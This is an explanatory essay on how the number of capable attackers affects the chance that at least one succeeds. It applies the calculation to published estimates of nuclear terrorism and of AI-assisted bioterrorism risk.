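# How the number of capable attackers affects the chance that at least one succeeds

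## The chance that at least one attacker succeeds

When many people, groups or states could each attempt the same kind of attack, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how many there are and how likely each is to succeed. Analysts reason this way about nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much security policy tries to limit the number of capable attackers. Governments guard weapons-grade uranium, and AI companies withhold some of their most capable models from the public, partly so that fewer people have the means to do great harm.

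The protection such policies provide varies enormously. Suppose a government could stop nine in ten of the people able to carry out some attack. If there were few such people, each with a slim chance of success, this would cut the chance of a successful attack by almost nine tenths. If there were so many that at least one would almost certainly succeed, it might barely reduce that chance, because the remaining tenth could still be enough to make a success very likely. A little probability theory distinguishes these cases and covers those in between.

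A capable actor is any person, group or state with the means to attempt the attack and some chance of success. Let N be the number of capable actors, and let p be the probability that a given capable actor succeeds within a stated period, such as a year. This p includes the chance that the actor tries at all, so a microbiologist who could make a weapon but almost certainly never will has a very small p. The overall probability is the probability that at least one actor succeeds within the period.

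### From everybody failing to somebody succeeding

The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail. Adding up the individual chances gives too high a figure. For ten actors with a 20% chance each, the sum would be 200%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common risk limits across AI companies, uses the correct method to calculate the probability that a hacker gets into a network either by phishing (tricking somebody into giving access) or by exploiting a software flaw. If phishing would work 30% of the time and the flaw 20%, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the chance that at least one works is 44%. Adding the two chances gives 50% because it counts twice the 6% of cases in which both would work.

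The same step works for any number of attackers. One actor fails with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, two of them both fail with probability (1 − p)², and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Either everybody fails or at least one succeeds, so

overall probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the ten actors with a 20% chance each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%.

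Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived this expression for well-meaning agents who each judge independently whether a project would do good, and who go ahead if they think so. In one of their examples, the project is harmful and each agent has about a 16% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. They also imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. If each country has the same 16% chance of error, the chance that at least one would wrongly proceed is 97%.

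### What has to be true of the attackers

The formula holds exactly when the actors are independent, have equal p and act over the same fixed period. Of these conditions, real attackers are most likely to violate independence, and their successes can be positively or negatively correlated.

A failed attack often alerts defenders. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how AI developers could argue that their systems are safe, objects to treating attempts separately because developers may notice a failed attempt and react. A catastrophe therefore requires one attempt to succeed before developers catch any. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of exposure, and the first exposure ends all further attempts. A hundred attempts in a row then have a 10% chance of producing a success, compared with 63% under the formula for independent attempts. Thousands more attempts would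 not raise the 10%, since the first success or exposure decides the outcome and exposure is nine times as likely as success.

Attackers can also help one another. The standard model of infection treats bacteria much as the formula treats attackers. In its classic version, as described in *Advancing risk assessment*, a study of the food-borne bacterium *Listeria*, every bacterium in a dose has the same independent chance of surviving the body's defences and causing an infection by itself. But *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* reports experiments in which this assumption failed. Researchers fed insects a fixed dose of bacterial spores with varying amounts of toxin. If independence held, each extra unit of toxin should have added a little less to the death rate than the one before, but at low doses each added more. Attackers who pool money or trade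 tools would produce the same pattern, since each newcomer would raise everyone else's p. Stopping nine in ten of them would then reduce the risk more than the formula implies.

The assumption that every actor has the same p is mostly a convenience. If the actors differ, the product of their separate chances of failure replaces (1 − p)^N, and the rest of the derivation still holds. However, a policy that stops only the least able 90% of actors will achieve less than the formula suggests. Shared uncertainty is a harder problem. This is doubt about a fact that raises or lowers every actor's p together, such as whether the attack is feasible at all, and it means that their chances of success are not independent.

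The probability p is larger for a decade than for a year, so it means little without a time horizon (the period it covers). The model in Sotos (2018), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts the number of actors times the number of years in the exponent, so ten times as many years have the same effect as ten times as many actors.

### Expected successes

Multiplying N by p gives the expected number of successes, λ (the Greek letter lambda): the average number of successes in the period. Two hundred actors with a 1% chance each have λ = 2. With λ in hand the formula becomes much simpler. The chance that everybody fails, (1 − p)^N, is the same number as e^(N ln(1 − p)), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. The chance that everybody fails is therefore about e^(−Np), and

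overall probability ≈ 1 − e^(−λ).

So for small p, only the product of p and the number of actors matters. A thousand actors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a million actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance, both give λ = 1 and a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance of no success is 37% even though the average is one, because some periods would bring two or more successes.

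The approximation is good for rare events. *Poisson approximation* (Novak, 2019), a survey of the mathematics, lists several upper bounds on the error. For equal p, one of them comes to p(1 − e^(−λ)), which is always less than p. So if each actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the approximate figure is within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact one, however many actors there are.

The approximation 1 − e^(−Np) is inaccurate when p is large. The exact exponent is −N ln(1 − p), which is always bigger than Np, so the approximation always puts the overall probability too low. The two exponents differ by half a percent at p = 0.01, about 5% at p = 0.1, and 39% at p = 0.5. If two attackers each have a 50% chance, the overall probability is 75%, but the approximation gives 63%. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an economic model of hacking with AI, avoids this error by defining λ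 differently. There N counts the points at which an attacker could get into a network, and λ is the sum of −ln(1 − q) over those points, where q is the chance of a breach at each. This makes 1 − e^(−λ) exact for any mixture of chances, but λ no longer equals the average number of successes, which is more useful for comparing threats.

### What a tenfold cut does

A tenfold cut in N, with everything else unchanged, also divides λ by ten. The table gives the result for five starting points, using the small-p approximation.

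| λ before the cut | Overall probability before | Overall probability after | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 54 | 85% |
| 2.6 | 93% | 23% | 70 | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 63% | 37 | 37% |
| 46 | practically 100% | 99% | 1 | 1% |

A tenfold cut in λ reduces the overall probability by a larger proportion when λ is smaller. When the probability is a few per cent, it nearly equals λ, so dividing λ by ten divides the probability by almost ten.

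The absolute fall, in percentage points, is small when λ is small, because there is little probability to remove. It rises to a peak as λ grows, then shrinks again. The chance that every attacker fails is e^(−λ) before the cut and e^(−λ/10) after it, so the absolute fall is e^(−λ/10) − e^(−λ). Setting the slope to zero gives e^(0.9λ) = 10, so the peak is at λ = ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.56. There, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds goes from 92.3% to 22.6%, a fall of just under 70 percentage points. The peak is broad, with a tenfold cut removing at least 50 points for λ between about 0.9 and 6.9, and at least 10 points for λ between about 0.12 and 23.

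For a single catastrophe of a given size, the absolute fall in probability is a better guide than the relative fall to how much expected harm a policy prevents, and the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. At λ = 0.1, a tenfold cut in λ removes about nine tenths of the risk. At λ = 10, the same cut leaves a catastrophe more likely than not, but it lowers the probability by more than four times as many percentage points.

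By λ = 46 the overall probability is saturated, meaning it is so close to its ceiling that a moderate change in N hardly alters it. Saturation depends on the size of the change as well as on λ. At λ = 10, halving the number of actors lowers the overall probability only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but a tenfold cut lowers it by 37 percentage points.

With a fairly large p, such as a 10% chance of success for each actor, the exact formula makes it almost certain that at least one of 1,000 actors succeeds. The probability is still 99.997% with 100 actors, then falls to 65% with 10 and 10% with one. Cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 stops 900 actors but lowers the probability by only about 0.003 percentage points, while cutting it from 10 to 1 stops nine actors and lowers the probability by 55 points. The first cut still has value because the number can't fall from 1,000 to 10 without passing through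 100, but a government that can make only that cut would barely reduce the probability.

### The effect of removing one more actor

For small changes economists use elasticity, here the percentage by which the overall probability falls when N falls by 1%. The slope of 1 − e^(−λ) is e^(−λ). Multiplying that by λ and dividing by the overall probability gives

elasticity = λ/(e^λ − 1).

When p is small, the elasticity, λ/(e^λ − 1), is the chance that only one attacker succeeds, given that at least one does. The chance of exactly one success is λe^(−λ), and dividing it by the chance of at least one success, 1 − e^(−λ), gives the elasticity. This makes sense because stopping one attacker prevents the catastrophe only if all the others would have failed.

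At λ = 0.1 the elasticity is 0.95. Stopping 1% of the attackers lowers the overall probability by almost 1%, because a success would nearly always be the only one. The elasticity is 0.58 at λ = 1 and about 0.21 at the point where a tenfold cut in attackers lowers the probability by the most percentage points. At λ = 10 it is 0.0005, because if one attacker were stopped, another would almost always succeed.

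Elasticity is a poor guide to the effect of large cuts in the number of actors. Multiplying the elasticity at λ = 10 by 90 suggests that stopping 90% of the actors would lower the overall probability by about 0.04%, but the actual fall is 37%. The elasticity rises as the number of actors falls, so most of the benefit comes from the last part of the cut.

### Large numbers and tiny chances

A large N does not by itself make a success likely. A million actors with a chance of one in a hundred million each have λ = 0.01 and an overall probability of about 1%. There is no saturation at that level, so a tenfold cut in λ would lower the probability to about 0.1%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that when many actors have access to a powerful technology, it takes only one to cause great devastation, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the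 warning in similar words. The warning is right about the harm one success could do, but how likely that success is remains a separate question.

A complicated attack can easily have a chance of success this small, because every stage has to go right. Anterola and colleagues calculate a cyberattack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its successive phases, each conditional on the earlier ones having worked. If each of five phases has a 10% chance, p is one in 100,000, and 10,000 such attackers give λ = 0.1, the top row of the table. Because the chances multiply, p can also rise quickly. If the chance of each phase doubled to 20%, p would grow 32-fold, λ would reach 3.2, and the overall probability would rise from 9.5% to 96% with the same number of attackers.

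Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a very large N is worrying even when p is small. In a passage on biological attacks reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". Adding the chances gives λ, which approximates the overall probability only when λ is small.

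Hendrycks and colleagues leave out that last condition. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They write that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is proportional to the number of such people, so orders of magnitude more people would mean orders of magnitude more risk. Suppose each of the 30,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of succeeding. Then λ would be 0.03 and the overall probability 3%. Ten times as many people would raise it to 26%, a little less than proportionally, and a hundred times as many would raise it to 95%. If the chance per person were instead one in a thousand, the original 30,000 would give λ = 30, and a tenfold cut in their number would still leave an overall probability of 95%. Both cases start with the same number of people, so we can't tell whether reducing that number would help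 without some idea of p.

### When one success is enough, and when harms add up

The overall probability is the right measure for single-success harm, where the first success does all the damage. Sotos's model is a clear example, because a civilisation can end only once. If the catastrophe does harm H, the expected harm is H × [1 − (1 − p)^N], or about H × (1 − e^(−λ)). With additive harm, every success does further damage h, so the expected harm is N × p × h, or λh, which keeps rising in proportion to λ. Anterola and colleagues use this second formula for cyberattacks, with N as the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits that N into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes per year. At λ = 46, a tenfold cut in λ removes 1% of the expected harm if one success is enough, and 90% of it if the harms add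 up.

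## Nuclear terrorism with a handful of groups

Very few groups are capable of nuclear terrorism, so it illustrates the formula at small N. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, estimated the risk in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He argued that doubling the number of sites holding bomb material need not double the risk, because a limited number of groups make a limited number of attempts. Some earlier models had treated the risk as proportional to the number of sites or the amount of material.

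In this case N is the number of terrorist groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of succeeding. Bunn thought N was probably zero until the late 1980s, when al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, began to take shape. By 2006 Bunn put N at one or two, with al Qaeda as the main candidate and some Chechen groups as another possibility.

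### From an attempt to an explosion

Bunn's worked example assumes two groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. That gives an expected 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. The 30% is partly guesswork. Bunn knew of three to six attempts over the previous fifteen years, which would give each of two groups a yearly chance of 10 to 20%, and chose a higher figure to allow for undetected attempts. Counting only the known attempts would lower the final ten-year estimate from 29% to between 11% and 21%.

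The model allows four routes to a bomb or its material.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance that such an attempt succeeds | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to 20%, the chance that an attempt gets the group a weapon or nuclear material. States are the least promising source because a government that handed over a bomb would lose control of it and risk devastating retaliation if anybody traced it back. A group that gets a weapon or material has a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that one attempt leads to a nuclear explosion is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

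An attempt fails with probability 0.944. Bunn raises this to the power of the expected number of attempts to get the chance that they all fail, so the overall probability is

- over one year, 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 3.4%;
- over ten years, 1 − 0.944^6 = 29%.

Bunn values the harm from an attack at $4 trillion, which covers the destruction and part of the wider economic and political damage. The expected loss is then about $1.17 trillion per decade.

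The fractional exponent of 0.6 is a shortcut, because the number of attempts must be a whole number. The stricter method gives each group its own p, which includes the chance that it makes an attempt: 0.3 × 0.056, or 1.7% a year. Two groups over ten years then have an overall probability of 28.7%, close to the 29.2% from the shortcut. When Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security experts in 2005, their average estimate of the ten-year probability was also 29.2%, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2024). Bunn says the match is a coincidence, and it is not further evidence for the inputs.

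### The same inputs with more groups and with fewer

Now suppose only the number of groups changes. Each group still makes three attempts per decade on average, and each attempt still has a 5.6% chance of success.

| Average number of groups | Expected attempts in ten years | Overall probability over ten years | Fall after a tenfold cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | practically 100% | 3 |
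| 20 | 60 | 97% | 68 |
| 2 | 6 | 29% | 26 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.4% | 3 |

With 200 groups, an attack is almost certain, and stopping 180 of them would still leave a 97% chance of one. With 20 groups, a tenfold cut lowers the probability by almost as many percentage points as a tenfold cut ever can. With two groups, it removes 88% of the risk, close to the 90% it would remove if risk were exactly proportional to the number of groups.

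An average of 0.2 groups could mean that one capable group exists for two years in every ten. It could also mean a 20% chance that one group exists for the whole decade, which gives a slightly lower overall probability of 3.2%. Bunn estimated that there were one or two capable groups in 2006, so a tenfold cut would mean that no capable group exists most of the time.

The saturation at 200 groups matters only for single-success harm. Bunn assumes this kind of harm when he multiplies the cost of one attack by the chance of at least one. With two groups this simplification is reasonable, because a second attack in the same decade is unlikely. Counting every attack would raise the expected loss only from $1.17 trillion to $1.34 trillion. But 200 groups would carry out about 34 successful attacks per decade, which would be far worse than one. With additive harm, cutting 200 groups to 20 would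 prevent 90% of the expected loss.

Two groups make as many attempts over a century as twenty groups do over a decade, so the overall probability is again 97%. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, makes a similar calculation in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), crediting the argument to the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 99.5%. If governments reduce the yearly chance to 1%, the 50-year chance falls to 39.5%. The same tenfold reduction lowers the probability by 60 percentage points over 50 years, but by only nine points over one year and less than one point over 500 years.

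The table's figures also depend on all groups being equally dangerous. Bunn notes that one could count some of the smaller jihadi groups separately from al Qaeda's central organisation, which would raise N but not raise the risk much, because those groups are so unlikely to succeed. If eighteen such groups join the original two, and each is one hundredth as likely to succeed as either of the original two, N rises to 20 but the overall probability is only about 31%. Cutting N tenfold by eliminating the eighteen minor groups would lower that probability by two points, compared with 68 points in the table, where all twenty groups are equal.

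### Fewer groups or weaker groups

Counterterrorism that eliminates some groups usually also weakens the rest. Bunn reports that a campaign that removed 20% of the groups and lowered the remaining groups' chance of success by 40% would reduce the ten-year probability of nuclear terrorism from 29% to 9.4%.

That result contains an arithmetic error. Bunn multiplies 0.034 by 0.6 to find the new chance of success per attempt, but 0.034 is the yearly probability for both groups together. The original chance per attempt is 0.056, so the new one is 0.056 × 0.6, or 0.0336. With 1.6 groups making 4.8 attempts in ten years, the model gives 1 − 0.9664^4.8, or about 15%, so the campaign halves the risk.

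The correction changes how counterterrorism compares with better security at nuclear sites. In Bunn's model, better site security halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed, and discourages a fifth of attempts. Bunn correctly calculates that this lowers the ten-year probability to 14%. Counterterrorism looks clearly better than site security on the published figures, but the two are about equal on the corrected ones.

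Most of the benefit of the counterterrorism campaign comes from weakening the groups that survive. Removing 20% of the groups would by itself lower the ten-year probability from 29% to 24%, while reducing the chance of success per attempt by 40% would by itself lower it to 19%. The second effect is larger because 40% is a bigger cut than 20%. Halving the number of groups gives 15.9%, and halving the chance per attempt gives 15.7%, so at this level of risk equal cuts to either have nearly the same effect. Bunn warns that counting only the groups removed can understate what a policy achieves. For example, Osama bin Laden might have gone on seeking a bomb but found it much harder to raise money and recruit the right people.

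### Twenty obstacles in a row

The political scientist John Mueller thinks Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is far too high. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he lists what terrorists would have to do to build and deliver a bomb made from stolen material. They would have to corrupt insiders, any of whom might betray them, and move the material a long way, probably with security forces in pursuit. They would need a well-equipped machine shop and a team of skilled people who could disappear from ordinary life without arousing suspicion. After months of secret work, they would have to smuggle a device weighing a ton or more into the target country and have competent accomplices waiting there.

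Mueller counts twenty such obstacles. If terrorists had a 50% chance of overcoming each one, which Mueller considers generous, they would overcome all twenty less than once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, they would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

Both authors multiply the chances of successive steps, so they disagree about the numbers they put in. For twenty steps to give Bunn's 5.6%, the chance of success at each step would have to average about 87%. Nobody has measured these chances, and over twenty steps, using 87% instead of 50% raises the result by a factor of almost 60,000. The number of steps also depends partly on how finely one divides the work. Ten steps at 50% each, instead of twenty, would give odds of about one in a thousand.

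Mueller's multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance that a group passes that obstacle after passing all the earlier ones. A group that had stolen the uranium, hidden a workshop and kept a team of engineers quiet for months would probably be unusually competent, and so more likely than an average group to pass the remaining obstacles. Mueller ignores this by giving every step the same 50%, so his one-in-a-million figure may be less generous to the terrorists than he intends.

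The evidence on whether terrorists could build the bomb is mixed. Mueller cites two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, who concluded that a group without a state behind it could hardly do it. But the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that repeated government studies have found it plausible that a sophisticated group could make a crude bomb. The technical requirements are straightforward if the group has highly enriched uranium, and states have almost always succeeded in their first nuclear test, even when nobody involved had built a bomb before. States have far more money and time than terrorists, though, and don't usually have to hide from the police. This evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 40%, but it makes it hard to believe that the technical work alone makes success a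 one-in-a-million event. To get odds that long, Mueller also needs theft, secrecy and smuggling to be very difficult.

### How far apart the estimates are

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, give the range of expert estimates as one in three billion to more than one in two per year. However, the low figure is Mueller's odds per attempt, and the high figure is from Allison's 2004 forecast that an attack was "more likely than not" within a decade.

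If Allison's forecast means 51% per decade, it comes to about 7% a year, twice Bunn's 3.4%. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, Mueller's longer odds come to about one in six billion a year. The highest estimate is still about 400 million times the lowest, so the correction does little to narrow the dispute. But it removes the suggestion that some experts expected an attack in any given year. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, objected to a claim of that kind on Arms Control Wonk (2007), pointing out that a 20% yearly chance would mean a nearly 90% chance over ten years. He thought the true figure was about ten times lower and called Bunn's calculation plausible.

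Events since then have weakened the case for the higher estimates, though not decisively. Allison bet colleagues that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 Allison forecast a chance of 51% or more for the decade ending in 2024, which also passed without an attack. Allison had argued that one decade without an attack proves very little, much as one toss of a slightly weighted coin does. Two such decades are somewhat stronger evidence, because their probability was 24% if Allison's odds were right both times, about 50% on Bunn's inputs, and practically 100% on Mueller's. They therefore favour Mueller's view over Allison's by about four to one and over Bunn's by about two to one. That should shift opinions a little, but it can't settle whether p is one in eighteen or one in a million.

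The absence of a nuclear attack may also mean that the odds fell. Allison credits the campaign that killed or captured most of al Qaeda's leaders and kept the rest busy trying to survive. If that is right, Bunn's count of two groups may have been fair for 2006 but too high a few years later.

### What such models are good for

Downes and Hobbs doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. They class it as a "virtual risk", risk researcher John Adams's term for dangers with too little data to support a probability. For example, Bunn's estimate of a 20% success rate on the black market draws on the experience of two groups, neither of which obtained any nuclear material. They also object that Bunn has to assume how often groups will try and which route they will choose, when a model should explain those decisions.

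Terrorists also adapt. Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take more hostages and attempt more assassinations. A tenfold cut by definition changes only N, but in practice, if governments destroyed one of two groups, its engineers might join the other and raise that group's p. The survivors might equally decide that a bomb was not worth the trouble. Bunn acknowledges that adversaries may respond to better security by building up their capabilities, but the model has no term for this.

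The National Academies reached a similar view of the evidence in 2023. Past cases are too rare to provide much direct evidence for estimating a probability, and the routes to an attack involve many interdependent factors. They also found no international agreement on how to assess the threat. In a 2024 report, the National Academies raised the concern that American agencies were paying less attention to nuclear terrorism as they turned to competition between great powers.

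Downes and Hobbs still think models like Bunn's are useful for organising an argument and showing where experts disagree. For example, Mueller and Bunn could agree on the number of groups and still disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, because their estimates of p differ so much.

### What the dispute means for a tenfold cut

With two groups, p hardly affects the share of the risk that a tenfold cut removes. The share is 88% with Bunn's inputs, and it is 90% with either of Mueller's figures because the overall probability is then so small that it is proportional to N.

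The harm that a tenfold cut prevents depends on each attempt's chance of success. At Bunn's rate of attempts and cost per attack, the cut prevents about $1 trillion of expected loss per decade if that chance is 5.6%, about $20 million if it is one in a million, and about $6,000 if it is one in 3.5 billion. Mueller accepts that a catastrophe may justify precautions even when it is unlikely, but argues that at some point the probability becomes low enough to ignore. Bunn replies, in effect, that it would have to be very low, since even a 1% chance per decade means an expected loss of $4 billion a year.

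With many groups, the share of risk removed by cutting their number would also depend on which estimates are used. On Bunn's inputs, cutting 200 groups to 20 would remove 3% of the risk, because an attack would still be almost certain. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the same cut would remove 90% of the risk, because 200 groups would have only about a 0.06% chance of an attack in ten years. At that success rate, roughly 350,000 groups would be needed for the expected number of successes in ten years to reach one.

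A government that can't tell whether Bunn or Mueller is right faces shared uncertainty. If it gives equal weight to Bunn's inputs and Mueller's one-in-a-million odds, the overall probability is about 15% for two groups and 50% for 200. Adding hundreds more groups would barely raise it, because there is a 50% chance that Mueller is right and practically every attempt fails. A tenfold cut from 200 groups would lower the probability by less than two percentage points, while the same cut from two groups would lower it by 13.

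## Lone attackers, engineered viruses and AI assistance

Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism has one or two capable groups, each fairly likely to try. By contrast, tens of thousands of people may already be able to make a dangerous virus, and AI could raise that to about a million, but hardly any of them would want to. Righetti (2025) estimated the resulting risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy.

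The estimate covers "lone wolf" attacks that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. A lone wolf means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The estimate excludes diseases that don't spread from person to person. N is the number of people who could make a known virus and release it before anybody stopped them, and p is the yearly chance that one of them tries and causes an epidemic.

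### How the model counts capable people

Righetti starts with everyone in the world who could afford the equipment, sorts them by training, and multiplies the size of each group by a series of shares. The table shows the central estimates if attackers get no further help from AI.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
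| Share able to make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid detection | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Attempts a year per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The capable people add up to 97,500. Righetti's published figure of 89,000 (90% range 23,000 to 405,000) differs slightly because it comes from simulations that vary the inputs at random. Multiplying the number of capable people by the attempt rates gives 0.0077 attempts a year, or about one every 130 years. A fifth of those attempts would cause epidemics, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%).

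Righetti's tables wrongly label the third row above as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The chapter that estimates it defines it as the share who succeed. If the label were right, trained biologists would be more than twice as likely as novices to get caught, and there would be about 230,000 capable people instead of 89,000. The same chapter mentions 50% for novices, but its table has 26%. Using 50% would raise N to about 170,000 but the yearly chance of an epidemic only to 0.19%, because the extra people so rarely try.

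Righetti then supposes that AI systems pass two tests. In a randomised trial, AI help raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. In a separate exercise, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. In this scenario, the share able to make a virus rises to 40% among the PhDs, 11% among the graduates and 1% among everybody else. Righetti also doubles the attempt rate of the two less-trained groups, reasoning that more people will try something that has become easier.

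The number of capable people rises to 981,000 (90% range 206,000 to 4.87 million), and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume that nobody adds safeguards in response.

### A million capable people and very few attempts

With 981,000 capable people and a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic, each person's yearly chance of success, p, is about one in 93 million. The expected number of successes, λ, is about 0.01 a year. At that p, λ would reach one only if there were about 93 million capable people.

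| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Chance over ten years | Chance over ten years after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help, central | 0.15% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| With AI help, central | 1.05% | 10% | 1% |
| With AI help, upper end of the 90% range | 12.75% | 74% | 13% |

On the central estimate, the risk is far from saturated even with close to a million capable people, so a tenfold cut in their number removes about 90% of it. At the upper end, the same cut removes a slightly smaller share, 83%, but far more percentage points. If the yearly chance stayed at 1.05% for a century, the probability of at least one success would be 65%, and a tenfold cut would lower it to 10%.

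The 74% assumes that each year's attackers succeed or fail independently, which conflicts with how Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic. The 20% in the first table comes from roughly multiplying three numbers: a 40% chance that any known virus could cause an epidemic on this scale, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. The 40% applies to all attackers together, because if no known virus would work, every attacker fails, however many there are. The overall probability therefore can't exceed 40% unless science produces a new candidate. With that ceiling, the upper estimate over ten years is 39% instead of 74%, and a tenfold cut still lowers it to 13%. The central estimate only falls from 10% to 9%.

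Uncertainty about the other inputs raises the expected risk. Righetti's central figures are medians, but expected harm depends on the average, and a small chance of a very high risk can pull the average well above the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as Righetti assumes for several inputs, the average yearly chance is closer to 3% than 1%. The ten-year probability, averaged the same way and without the 40% ceiling, is about 17%, and a tenfold cut lowers it to between 2% and 3%.

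### The people AI would add

In Righetti's model, AI help multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven, because most of the added people have little training and Righetti assumes that such people try less often. Biologists with PhDs are a fifth of the capable people today but account for about three quarters of the risk, a share that would fall to about a fifth with AI help.

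A tenfold cut from 981,000 would leave about 98,000 capable people, close to the number without AI help. The formula's tenfold cut shrinks every group equally, which would lower the yearly chance to 0.105%. But taking the AI help away would mostly remove novices and leave the PhDs, so the chance would fall only to 0.15%. Limits on access to AI models would therefore reduce the chance somewhat less than a tenfold cut in N would, even if they kept the help from everybody.

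The higher attempt rate for PhDs is disputed. Righetti argues that PhDs are more aware of the option and more likely to think it would work, and notes that the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Several of the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become extremists, partly because they tend to be better off. If PhDs tried only as often as other graduates, the yearly chance without AI would be about 0.05%, and AI help would raise it to 0.9%. The risk with AI would be much the same as under the higher attempt rate, but the increase due to AI would be 19-fold instead of sevenfold.

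Whether AI raises N or the success rate depends partly on how N is defined. Righetti counts only people who could succeed, so better laboratory skills raise N. One could instead fix N at the 220 million people who can afford the equipment and say that AI raises p. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the harm from terrorism as the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity. They count a larger pool of capable attackers as a higher attempt rate, and judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. This judgement covers only the direction of the changes, and it assumes that terrorists get access to sufficiently capable AI.

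The change in willingness affects λ under any of these schemes. If AI improved people's skills but did not change their attempt rates, the first table's arithmetic would give a yearly chance of about 0.7%. Doubling the attempt rates of the less-trained groups as well raises it to 1.1%. Righetti also tried the two effects separately for science graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their laboratory success rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their attempt rate rose to one per million. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

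AI could also make each attack worse without increasing the number of capable people. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI or other technology also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. N stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. Cutting N would still reduce the risk, but counting capable people would not show that the risk had grown.

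### How often anybody would try

The attempt rate is the least certain input to the chance of an epidemic. For biologists with PhDs, Righetti's 90% range is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year, which spans a factor of 100. The ranges for the number of these biologists and for their laboratory success each span a factor of 10, and the range for an attack becoming an epidemic spans a factor of 4. For graduates, the range for laboratory success is wider, at a factor of 40, but still narrower than the range for the attempt rate.

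Righetti estimated the rate of attempts in several ways. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A calculation from the number of people with extreme beliefs gave a lower bound between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million. Surveyed experts and forecasters gave figures as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thought unreasonable and treated as an upper limit.

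Righetti also uses attempts to assassinate American presidents as a comparison, putting them at 32 per 400 million people-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year. This seems far too high. The United States now accumulates 400 million people-years in little more than one year, but the 32 plots span the decades since the Second World War. Over that period, the rate is roughly 0.002 per million people a year, about fifty times lower.

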